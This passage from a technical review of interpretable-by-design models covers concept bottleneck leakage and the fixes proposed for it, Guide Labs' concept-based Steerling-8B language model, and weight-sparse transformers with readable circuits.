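A *hard* bottleneck removes the spare digits. Havasi and colleagues train the label predictor on true concept values and give it only zeros and ones when the model is in use. It never has the chance to learn a code hidden in the scores. These are their results on the birds, where the 112 concepts are enough to determine the species:

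| Bottleneck | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Getting every concept right is a strict test, since a model that was 99% accurate on each of 112 independent concepts would pass only about a third of the time. Still, the soft model with λ = 0.01 almost never produced a correct explanation. This failure didn't show in its accuracy at naming species, which was about the same as the best model's.

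The plain hard model lost about three points of accuracy because it predicts each concept separately. When it can't tell whether an animal has fur or scales, it may assign real probability to the animal having both. A soft model can learn to work around such combinations. Havasi and colleagues instead predict the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions to make each new one. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and improved the concept predictions, though by their figures the bird model took about five times as long to train as a soft one.

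No rearrangement of the concepts can supply information that they do not contain. Havasi and colleagues measure the shortage with a completeness score,

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

where I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The top line is what the concepts reveal about the label, and the bottom line is what the concepts and the input reveal together. In the three-fact task the label carries one bit. Two facts settle it half the time and otherwise leave it even, so they supply half a bit and C is 0.5.

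When C is below 1, Havasi and colleagues add a *side channel* of yes-or-no variables with no assigned meaning. Koh and colleagues had warned that such a channel might also carry information about the named concepts, so that correcting a concept would no longer have a clean effect. In Havasi and colleagues' tests, the side channel closed the accuracy gap with soft models and corrections mostly stayed effective, though they helped less at first when the bird model had only one or two groups of concepts. A user can also switch the channel off to see how well the model performs using only its named concepts.

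*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that hard concepts can leak too, though less. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a good deal about an image. Havasi and colleagues' design probably protects against leakage as much by training the label predictor on true values as by rounding the scores.

### Measuring how much leaks

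Concept accuracy is a poor guide to leakage, because rounding a score to yes or no discards the very digits that carry the leak. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare mutual information instead. Their *concepts-task leakage* score (CTL) is based on how much more a learned concept reveals about the label than the true concept does:

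I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)

Their *interconcept leakage* score (ICL) makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

The grade of a tumour (how aggressive it looks) and its stage (how far it has spread) are correlated but clinically defined separately. If a model's predicted grade contains more information about the stage than the real grade does, it will mislead a doctor who reads the two as separate findings.

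The slot with w = 9 shows how sensitive such a measure can be. It holds a + b/6, which correlates with a at 0.986, so it appears to encode almost nothing but a. If a and b are normally distributed, the true concept carries 1.66 bits of information about the target and the slot carries 2.68, about one bit more.

Parisini and colleagues checked the scores against an independent sign of leakage. They took the accuracy of a separate label predictor trained on the true concepts and subtracted the accuracy of the model under test after correcting all its concepts. A large difference means the model's own label predictor had learned to rely on something other than the concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation with this difference was between 0.49 and 0.84 for CTL and between 0.41 and 0.86 for ICL. Both usually did better than an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, which also gave high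 readings for hard models that could not leak.

Squaring the correlations shows that CTL accounts for between about a quarter and 70% of the variation, which is enough to screen candidate models but not to certify one. Part of the mismatch may come from using response to corrections as the yardstick, since Parisini and colleagues point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still leak. A low score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found a design with clean concepts that scored near zero because it predicted the label from the image without using those concepts.

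A simpler check compares a model's accuracy when it uses its own concept predictions with its accuracy when it receives all the true concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this test, along with retraining on shuffled concept labels, and finds strong leakage in a popular "label-free" design, which doesn't need people to annotate concepts. The leakage again occurs because the label predictor takes continuous scores as input.

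### The case for allowing some leakage

All this work treats leakage as a defect, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate it makes concept models useless for most real tasks. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. A model confined to an incomplete list can't be accurate. By this argument, designers should let the missing information through and control how it reaches the prediction.

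Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept models and found that 72 of them used the bird dataset, partly because so few datasets have concept labels. Labelling m concepts takes m times as much work as labelling one, and for most existing datasets it is unclear whether the concepts are complete. Generating concepts with a language model takes less work, but Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the resulting classifiers still perform worse than ordinary networks, so the generated concept lists must be missing something too.

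Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Let C be the true concepts, and split the network's representation into the parts that a correction changes, C̄, and the rest, R. *Sufficiency* requires

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

so that R contains everything the input reveals about the label beyond the concepts. *Localisation* requires the information that each concept adds about the label to sit in the part that a correction changes, and not in R. In the example, a benign network would keep a in the slot, put b in a separate variable r, and output 3z + r.

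That network doesn't leak by the definition used so far, because its slot contains only a. Espinosa Zarlenga counts any route around the concepts as leakage, while Havasi and colleagues present their side channel as a fix for leakage. Some of the dispute is therefore about what "leakage" means. The substantive proposal is to move b out of the mislabelled slot and into an open residual, much like the one the post-hoc explanation "3a" leaves.

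Having somewhere to put b does not make the network use the slot. Say the network can only estimate a, with an error e, and copies some of this estimate into r as well, so that the output is

u(a + e) + r, where r = (3 − u)(a + e) + b

The prediction is the same for every u, so the ordinary losses don't favour any value. At u = 0 the slot is an ornament, and correcting it changes nothing. Espinosa Zarlenga's answer is an *intervention loss*, the label loss after every concept has been set to its true value:

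L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x) with all concepts corrected), y)

When the slot is corrected to a, the remaining error is (3 − u)e, which is zero only at u = 3. The loss makes the network take a from the slot because only the slot sometimes holds the exact value of a.

Espinosa Zarlenga proves a more general link between this loss and sufficiency. If corrections affect only the concept parts and the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest possible value of L_int is

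H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The first term is the uncertainty that remains about the label once the concepts are known, and it depends only on the data. Minimising L_int therefore pushes as much of the missing information as possible into R. There is no similar proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to follow from the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

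The intervention loss also explains why Havasi and colleagues' side channel worked so well. They trained its label predictor on the true concepts and the unnamed variables, which amounts to minimising L_int.

### How the leaky model performed

The main test used the bird dataset with only 22 of its 112 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independently trained bottleneck, which has very little leakage, with a hybrid that had 500 extra free activations and was trained with L_int. The hybrid identified the correct species 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the independent bottleneck. Their concept predictions were almost equally good, with AUCs of 93.65% and 93.90%. The hybrid also had higher accuracy overall as corrections were added.

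Without L_int, corrections on this task barely changed the predictions of several leaky designs, and made some designs worse. Adding the loss fixed most of them. It even affected a network trained with no concept loss, where the simulated corrections were applied to 22 ordinary neurons, each assigned to a concept. After training, those neurons predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8.

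The intervention loss can't help if a correction erases the leaked information. In the one-slot example, setting the slot to *a* leaves an error of 1, whatever else the network has learned. This matches the results on an animal dataset reduced to 9 of its 85 concepts, where soft bottlenecks trained jointly with L_int started out more accurate than the strict model but lost accuracy as more corrections were made.

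Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the hybrid is no less interpretable than the strict model by the usual measures. Both have linear label predictors, so the five activations with the largest weights can be listed for each species. On average, the two models' lists shared 4.31 entries, about as many as the lists of two strict models trained from different random starts (4.45). When the hybrid was trained without L_int, the overlap was only 2.01.

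This shows that the hybrid ranks its concepts sensibly, but it is little evidence of how much the concepts explain. If five concepts had a weight of 1, the other concepts had a weight of 0, and all 500 free activations had a weight of 0.1, the top five would all be concepts. Yet if the activations varied equally and independently, half of the variance in the species' score would come from the free ones (500 × 0.1² = 5 × 1²). The accuracies also suggest that the concepts leave much unexplained. The hybrid was right and the strict model was wrong on at least a quarter of the test birds, and a user is unlikely to learn why from a list of 22 concepts.

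Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that a strict model with the same concepts explains no more and is much less accurate. This argument is persuasive for a user who wants a good classifier that accepts hints, but less so for someone who has to justify a decision. The strict model's concepts account for its whole prediction, including its mistakes. Reporting the accuracy with and without the free activations, as Havasi and colleagues do, would let both kinds of user judge for themselves.

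### When correcting one concept makes things worse

L_int tests a model with every concept corrected, but a person checking a bird photograph will probably fix two or three attributes and stop. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, study what happens when only some concepts have been corrected. Their coauthors include Espinosa Zarlenga, who had defended leakage, and Banerji, who had warned against it as a senior author of Parisini and colleagues' paper.

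Correcting only some of the concepts can make a prediction worse, even without leakage. Suppose a network adds two concept scores whose true values are both 5. If it scores them 7 and 3, its total of 10 is still right. Correcting both scores keeps the total at 10, but correcting only the 7 lowers it to 8.

Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a concept can do any amount of harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. When a correction changes the concept but not the residual, the label predictor may receive a combination that was absent from its training data, and the two conditions don't restrict its output there. The conditions therefore can't be treated as a guarantee. This is a limited objection to the position paper, since Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that they can't ensure useful corrections without a suitable label predictor.

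Verghese and colleagues built 80 sets of 50 bird concepts, trained hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int, the fully corrected models did slightly better than the uncorrected ones. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss still rose above its uncorrected level at some point. This happened more often when the concept set left out more of what the task required.

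They therefore add a *monotonic intervention loss*. Each training step corrects a random set of concepts, then one more, and penalises any rise in the loss caused by the extra correction. The penalty can change the residual and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, so training can't reduce it by making those predictions less accurate. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the worst rise along an order shrank by 93% on average. Accuracy stayed at about 78%.

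Half of the orders still count as harmful, but any increase counts, however small. The worst increase averaged 0.0004 with the new loss, compared with 0.0054 under L_int alone. These are averages over many birds, so a single user could still see a correct prediction turn wrong. The random orders may also differ from the ones people would choose.

Researchers still disagree about which kinds of leakage are acceptable. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that extra information about the task can be useful if the designer controls it, but that it is always undesirable for a concept to encode other concepts. *Concept embedding models*, which Espinosa Zarlenga helped to develop, are harder to judge. They represent each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction only selects between them. Any other information in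 the selected vector remains, so these models can respond well to corrections while leaking heavily. In 2025 Parisini and colleagues wrote that this leakage cast serious doubt on the models' interpretability. The abstract of the published version is milder and describes the leakage about the task as part of the design, but it also reports leakage between concepts.

Unfamiliar inputs are another open problem. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that current concept models have a weakness when people correct concepts on inputs unlike the training data. The position paper acknowledges that leaked information may also include shortcuts, such as a link between a species and its background, but sets the issue aside as a general problem of neural networks. Shortcuts are also a specific problem for bottlenecks, because a free channel lets background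 information bypass the concepts. The strict bird models resisted misleading backgrounds because every prediction had to pass through concepts that many species share.

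## Pretraining a language model on a library of concepts

The bird classifiers had at most 112 concepts, which people had already labelled in the photographs. A language model needs concepts for almost any subject, and nobody has labelled a trillion words of text by hand. Madsen and colleagues automated the labelling and used the labels to train Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights and a layer of concepts that was there from the start of training. They work for Guide Labs, a San Francisco startup that sells this approach, and most of the measurements below are the company's own. In June 2026 Guide Labs launched Clarity, a product that lets users run the model.

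Earlier concept bottlenecks for language models covered a much smaller range of concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues had ChatGPT define concepts for three text-classification datasets. The concepts for one set of news articles were categories such as sport, business and technology. Madsen and colleagues consider such labels good but far too narrow for general text.

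### Building the library

Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million short chunks. They used Mistral-Small-3.1, an open language model with 24 billion weights, to write 10 to 15 tags for each chunk. A passage about a Pokémon game received tags such as "video-games", "explanatory" and "technical". This produced about 14 million different tags, many of them near-synonyms.

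They then turned each tag into a vector and sorted the vectors into 80,000 clusters, so that tags like "missing pet" and "missing dog" could end up in the same cluster. Mistral scored the clusters for coherence, and about 17,000 failed. It named and described the rest, and several rounds of merging removed near-duplicates. Adding about 126 labels from fixed lists for tone, demographic references and alignment brought the library to 33,732 concepts. Most are topics. Science accounts for 38%, and only 8 labels concern alignment, so the library is probably better for identifying a text's topic than for spotting deception.

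A much smaller model then learned to assign these concepts and labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks. Its labels are rough. Mistral rated how well they fitted chunks from outside the smaller model's training data, and the average was 2.94 out of 5. A score of 2, meaning the concept is only weakly present, counted as a success. A missing label also doesn't mean the concept is absent, because nobody checked for absences.

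### Testing the names on people

Mistral both named the concepts and judged them, so it could have approved fluent names for meaningless clusters. To check, Madsen and colleagues took 100 concepts and listed the words unusually common in the chunks labelled with each one. Nine people saw only these words, proposed a name, and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They rated the words as recognisable in 55% of responses, borderline in 27%, and incoherent in 17%.

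Eight people then rated how well various names fitted the word lists, without knowing who or what had written each name:

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar vector | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that the names aren't arbitrary. Mistral had seen 50 to 100 tags for each cluster while the participants had only the word lists, so the result doesn't show that Mistral is better at naming than people. The ratings cover 34 concepts, a thousandth of the library. They also test only whether a name fits the text that carries its label, so a name could rate well even if the matching variable inside Steerling-8B encoded something else.

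### An exact sum

A language model ends by turning its last set of activations, the *hidden state* h, into a score for every possible token. The score for token y is h·W_y, where W_y is that token's list of output weights. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ

û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ

Kᵢ is a learned vector for named concept i, and kᵢ is its activation, between 0 and 1. Uⱼ and uⱼ are the same for 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which start without labels and get their content from training. The residual ε is whatever the other two parts leave out. In the finished model, k̂ uses the 32 strongest named concepts and û the 128 strongest unnamed ones. Because the output step is linear, the score splits the same way:

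ℓ_y = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

A user can therefore list how much each concept added to the score of the word that the model chose.

The residual is defined as h − k̂ − û, so the three parts add up to h exactly, whatever vectors are used. Even 33,732 random vectors would split an ordinary language model's scores just as exactly. Whether the named terms mean anything depends on how training shaped them.

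### The training losses

Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model. Instead of always predicting the next token, it learns to restore tokens hidden at random, and it writes in blocks of 64, filling in the tokens it is most confident about first. Training minimises

L = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

with equal weights. L_LM measures the errors on hidden tokens. L_concept compares the named activations with the labels. Since a label covers a whole chunk, the loss first combines the activations of concept c at the hidden tokens t into the probability that c appears at least once:

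1 − Πₜ (1 − k_c,t)

One activation of 0.9 makes this 0.9, and 75 activations of 0.03 make it almost 0.9. The labels therefore don't determine which words in a chunk express a concept.

The other two losses adjust only the unnamed part:

L_rec = average of ‖û − (h − k̂_true)‖²

where k̂_true is the named part computed from the labels. This trains the unnamed concepts to rebuild everything that the labels leave out. L_indep penalises covariance between k̂ and û, which discourages the unnamed concepts from repeating the named ones.

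These losses don't stop the model from ignoring the named concepts, so Madsen and colleagues made two changes to discourage this. They fed the true labels into the output step in place of the model's predictions, always at first and half the time later in pretraining. They phased this out during *mid-training*, a shorter second stage on 150 billion tokens. They also dropped the residual at random, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, so the model had to put useful information elsewhere, though that could still be in the unnamed concepts.

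The finished model has a concept loss of 0.002, averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. In a held-out sample, the labelling model assigned about 8 concepts per chunk. A model that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002, so the low loss doesn't show that the finished model detects concepts well. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts. If that AUC compares concepts within a chunk, a concept that is present still ranks below about 1,280 absent ones on average.

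### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model *inherently interpretable*, with respect to a particular kind of explanation, if its training meets five conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The parts that the explanation names help to compute the output |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention to within a tolerance ξ |
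| Validity | Training has prepared the model for that intervention |
| Interpretation | The description of each part correctly says what it encodes |
| Coverage | The parts account for at least a share ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest |

Nativeness, agreement and validity make up causal faithfulness, and interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness.

In Steerling-8B, changing an activation kᵢ just before the output step, with the other parts held fixed, changes the score by exactly the predicted amount. If the residual were recalculated after the edit, it would absorb the change and the score wouldn't move. The guarantee also doesn't cover edits in earlier layers, where the company applies most of its steering.

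For input attribution, hiding a token from Steerling-8B is a fairer test than deleting an input from an ordinary network, because Steerling-8B was trained with hidden tokens throughout. The company's attribution tool is less clearly valid. It averages gradients along a line from the hidden token's vector to the real token's vector. Madsen and colleagues describe the points on this line as familiar states, but training included only the two endpoints.

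The weak point is that a model could meet the interpretation condition with its named concepts and the coverage condition with its unnamed ones. Coverage includes the unnamed concepts, which start without any description that could be right or wrong, and the definition sets no value for ζ.

The company also offers to trace outputs to training data. The release announcement describes this as finding the data that drove an output, but Madsen and colleagues claim only that the tracing finds similar passages, and say explicitly that they don't estimate influence.

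### How much do the named concepts carry?

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage with a *concept contribution* score:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The score averages 0.876 after mid-training, but it doesn't distinguish the named part's contribution from the unnamed part's. Contributions of 1, 6 and 1 from the named part, the unnamed part and the residual give a score of 0.875, and so do contributions of 6, 1 and 1. A user who wants an explanation in words would much prefer a model with the second set. Taking absolute values can also hide cancellation. Contributions of 10, −9 and 1 give a score of 0.95, although the total is only 2 and the residual supplies half of it.

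Madsen and colleagues don't report separate shares for named and unnamed concepts. The only outside measurement comes from Morishige (2026), *Can You See What's Inside?*, which used the released base model. For the sentence "Python is a popular programming language", named concepts accounted for only 7–18% at each token, and unnamed ones made up most of the rest. This evidence is thin because it comes from one short sentence and Morishige doesn't define the measure clearly. Still, the figure is below the 20% that named concepts would have if all 160 active concepts contributed equally, since 32 of them are named. If the figure is a share of the concept contribution, named concepts make up about 6–16% of the whole.

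Guide Labs can name the other concepts afterwards by listing the tokens that each one promotes, as its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes. Some turned out to represent British spelling, typing errors or broken Unicode, none of which was in the library. This is post-hoc explanation, so the names need checking just as the labels on an SAE's features do. On the company's own coherence score, most unnamed concepts fell around 0.20–0.30, compared with 0.35–0.45 for the named ones.

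The vectors for the unnamed concepts must also overlap heavily. To save memory, the model stores them as the product of two thin matrices of rank 256, so all 101,196 vectors lie in a 256-dimensional subspace. Madsen and colleagues say that the module avoids superposition because every concept has its own vector. This spares researchers from searching for the vectors, but the vectors still overlap.

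Madsen and colleagues kept the residual, although they point out that removing it would raise the concept contribution to 1.0 by construction. When they tried removing it in a model with about 1.5 billion weights, the prediction loss was worse from the start and never recovered. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%.

This result seems to conflict with two earlier reports from the company. The release announcement says that deleting the residual from the finished 8-billion-weight model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible, because random dropping had trained this model to work without a residual, and the benchmarks may not reflect small losses in prediction. The later result is harder to reconcile with *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail,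 Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), which used a module with no residual and found almost no loss of accuracy. The rank-256 storage may partly explain the difference, since it limits what the unnamed concepts can rebuild and the 2025 description doesn't mention it.

The separation between named and unnamed concepts is also less certain than it looks. The independence score, where lower is better, improved from 1.91 to 1.55 in mid-training and worsened to 2.86 after instruction tuning. Like concept whitening, it measures only linear dependence, so it could be zero even if the unnamed part completely determined a named concept. Madsen and colleagues defend the linear test because the output scores are linear too. That is reasonable for avoiding double counting, but a user who suppresses a concept still can't be sure that the unnamed part doesn't encode it.

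### Do the concept vectors match their names?

For a sample of named concepts, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens whose scores each concept's vector raises most and had Mistral rate how well those tokens matched the concept's name and description. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means some tokens fit but many are off-topic, and 4 means most fit.

This is better evidence than the concept contribution, because no pretraining loss directly rewarded the match. Mid-training did reward something close to it, by teaching the model to respond to steering with words typical of the concept, so the score at the end of pretraining, 3.73, is cleaner evidence than the score after mid-training.

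The training procedure makes even that score less surprising. Whenever the true labels replaced the predictions, training added the vector for a concept such as "tenant-landlord legal relations" to the hidden state in chunks with that label, then adjusted the vector to predict those chunks better, so the vector would naturally come to promote words like "eviction". In smaller runs where the use of true labels fell to zero, the score stalled near 2.6 instead of climbing to about 3.7. The match therefore seems to depend on using true labels, though it is still real. A check by people would make it more convincing, since Mistral also wrote the names.

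A vector can promote the right words but be active at the wrong time. Morishige found that "popular" strongly activated a concept whose main tokens were "popular" and "famous", but the strongest concept for "Python" concerned the names of data types rather than the programming language. The activations are also soft scores, so they can leak information as soft scores do in concept classifiers. None of the company's four metrics tests for leakage within the named concepts.

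### Steering with the concepts

To steer the model towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues add its vector to the hidden states of several layers while the model writes. They tested this on 72 concepts. A judge scored each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for how well it read:

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
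| Pretrained model, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Pretrained model, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Mid-trained model, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the writing was worse. In the pretrained model, it also failed on many of the less common concepts, and roughly a third never activated at any strength. Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model had never been trained with such an intervention, which violates their own validity condition. They added four short steering phases to mid-training. In a controlled comparison, these raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14, with little change in the concept score or on standard benchmarks.

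Morishige also found a clear effect. Boosting the tenant-landlord concept turned advice about choosing an apartment into a passage about evictions, but weights of 3 or more produced repeated tokens.

These results partly answer an objection in a forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*. According to the post, training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The concept vectors clearly can affect the output, but the low share that Morishige measured suggests that the model often relies very little on them when no one is steering it.

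### Does the cost grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues base their claim of a small, fixed offset on small models trained with and without the concept module, in both the diffusion design and the ordinary left-to-right one. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo had already called interpretability a "fixed tax" after comparing each design at three model sizes and finding that the curves with and without the module were almost parallel.

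The newer fits are harder to interpret. The exponent below describes how fast the loss falls as compute grows, and the last column is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute:

| Design | Exponent | Remaining loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52–1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49–1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95–2.84) |
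| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14–2.47) |

The offset that Madsen and colleagues describe is a shift in the exponents, so its effect compounds as compute grows. For the diffusion models, every tenfold increase in compute would improve the concept model's loss by about 4% relative to the ordinary model's. Taken literally, this trend implies that the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

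Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes to a distortion in the smallest models. The library is the same size in every run, so the module takes up about 89% of a model with a 10-million-weight backbone but only 4% of Steerling-8B. This handicaps the small models and makes the improvement with scale look faster than it is. The explanation is plausible, but it means the true slope is unknown. It could equal the ordinary models' slope, which would mean a roughly fixed penalty relative to those models, or it could be flatter, which would mean the penalty grows with scale.

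The direct comparison is also limited to between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, where runs with and without the module overlap. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², and Madsen and colleagues have no ordinary model of that size trained on the same data. They extrapolated from the small concept models across a 250-fold increase in compute and predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. This was a good prediction of the measured loss of 2.72, and much closer than the 2.25 from a simple power law. It shows that concept models roughly follow their own trend, but not how they compare with ordinary models at that scale.

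Under the scaling rule used earlier, a 4% higher loss corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 in compute. A growing performance gap would produce a miss in this direction, but other problems could explain it equally well. Late in pretraining, for instance, the schedule hid so many tokens that the model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell by about a quarter from its peak.

So the data support a weaker claim than "no growing tax". The module seems to impose only a small penalty in small models, and nothing suggests that the penalty rises steeply, but nobody has tested whether it stays fixed at the scale of Steerling-8B. The module's share of the weights shrinks as the model grows only if the library stays the same size. Madsen and colleagues hope for millions of concepts, but with the present design, a million named concepts would need about 8 billion weights, as many as the whole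 model has now.

They also report that interpretability improves with scale, and all four of their metrics did improve with compute. At 8 billion weights, however, the concept contribution (0.876) and the label match (3.77) were slightly below the predicted 0.915 and 3.87. For independence, a fit based on compute predicted 2.16, and another based on model size and data predicted 0.62. The measured value was 1.55, which is better than one prediction and worse than the other.

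### The finished model and its peers

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 10% lower in relative terms than the 57.8% average of six peers trained with more compute. It beats LLaMA 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but is far behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%).

The gap is larger for the versions tuned to follow instructions, which are closer to what a customer would use. On six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 33.6% and five peers average 45.4%, a relative shortfall of 26%. Of the five, only LLaMA 2 scores lower than Steerling-8B. As with the base models, the smaller training budget explains part of the gap, and a corpus with little mathematics or code probably explains some of it too.

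The matched runs avoid these differences but can't show whether diffusion makes a model weaker or slower than left-to-right generation would. Madsen and colleagues chose diffusion partly because it makes input attribution and steering easier, but they compare each concept model only with an ordinary model of the same design. Any disadvantage of diffusion would still affect someone using the concept model. Morishige got only 1.5 to 3 tokens per second, considerably slower than a left-to-right model of the same size, though immature software and poor support for that machine's processor probably account for part of the difference.

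## Training networks with sparse connections

Guide Labs had to assemble 33,732 concepts and label billions of passages before Steerling-8B could learn to use them. A designer can avoid that work by fixing only the form of the explanation, training the network to use few connections or few active neurons. Researchers then find out what each part means after training. This allows the network to learn concepts that nobody thought to list. But the parts are unlabeled, like an SAE's features, so any labels that people give them need checking.

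### An early attempt with a new activation function

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic tried to make neurons more readable by changing the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. Their *softmax linear unit* (SoLU) makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

In a layer of four neurons, if one neuron's input is 3 and the others' are 0, that neuron outputs 2.6. If two neurons have an input of 3 and the other two have 0, the first two each output only 1.4. A neuron therefore responds most strongly when few others are active, which favours giving each concept its own neuron.

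Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, credit SoLU with increasing the share of neurons that respond to a single recognisable concept, without making the model worse at predicting text. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, point out, as Anthropic's own researchers had, that lowering activations can hide a neuron's other meanings without removing them. A neuron that outputs 2.6 for one concept and 0.1 for another seems to respond to only one concept, but a later layer can multiply the 0.1 by a large weight and use it.

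### Removing almost all the weights

In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead of the activations, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code to solve

minimise over M: L(M), subject to ‖W‖₀ ≤ K for each weight matrix W

where ‖W‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights in W. After every update, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The limit tightened gradually over the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A milder limit kept about a quarter of the activations.

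The layers of a transformer communicate through the *residual stream*, a list of numbers, or channels, that each layer reads from and adds to. Connecting 5 neurons to a concept takes 50 weights if the concept is spread across 10 channels, but only 5 if it has a channel to itself. A limit on the number of nonzero weights therefore favors putting concepts in separate channels.

The model has one dense part, a table of about 4 million entries that scores every possible next token from the current token alone. The sparse weights therefore don't have to store which tokens often follow each other. The table is large, but each entry has an obvious meaning.

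### How the model closes a quotation

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string.

For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do the job alone. The *nodes* of a circuit are individual neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads or writes a residual channel. Its *edges* are the nonzero weights between them. A switch on each node either leaves it working or freezes it at its average activation over the training text, which researchers call *mean ablation*. The search sets the switches to minimise

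task loss + k × number of nodes left working

and adjusts the result to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer turns the opening quotation mark into two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it shows where the string began. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string is about to end, a later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there. The copied signal favours a double mark if it is positive and a single one if it is negative.

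This is a complete account of how the pruned model does the task, down to individual weights. But the circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect its four main components to the rest of the network. Some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others also respond to unrelated things. The researchers chose this circuit and two others to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

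### Sixteen times fewer edges

When Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense one with the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Their main measure of size is the number of edges, which favours the sparse model because pruning removes whole nodes rather than individual edges. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense circuit has 100 edges even if only ten of them matter, while a sparse circuit may have just those ten. Part of the difference therefore comes from counting edges in a model that was trained to have few of them.

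The researchers also tested whether each circuit was sufficient and necessary for its task. By design, each circuit still did its task when they froze the rest of the model. When they froze only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. The second result is stronger evidence because the search had not optimised for it.

The best evidence comes from a task in which the model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether this average is above a threshold. Averaging is a poor way to count because the result also depends on the length of the text. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 in 20 tokens but 0.05 in 40, the same as one bracket in 20.

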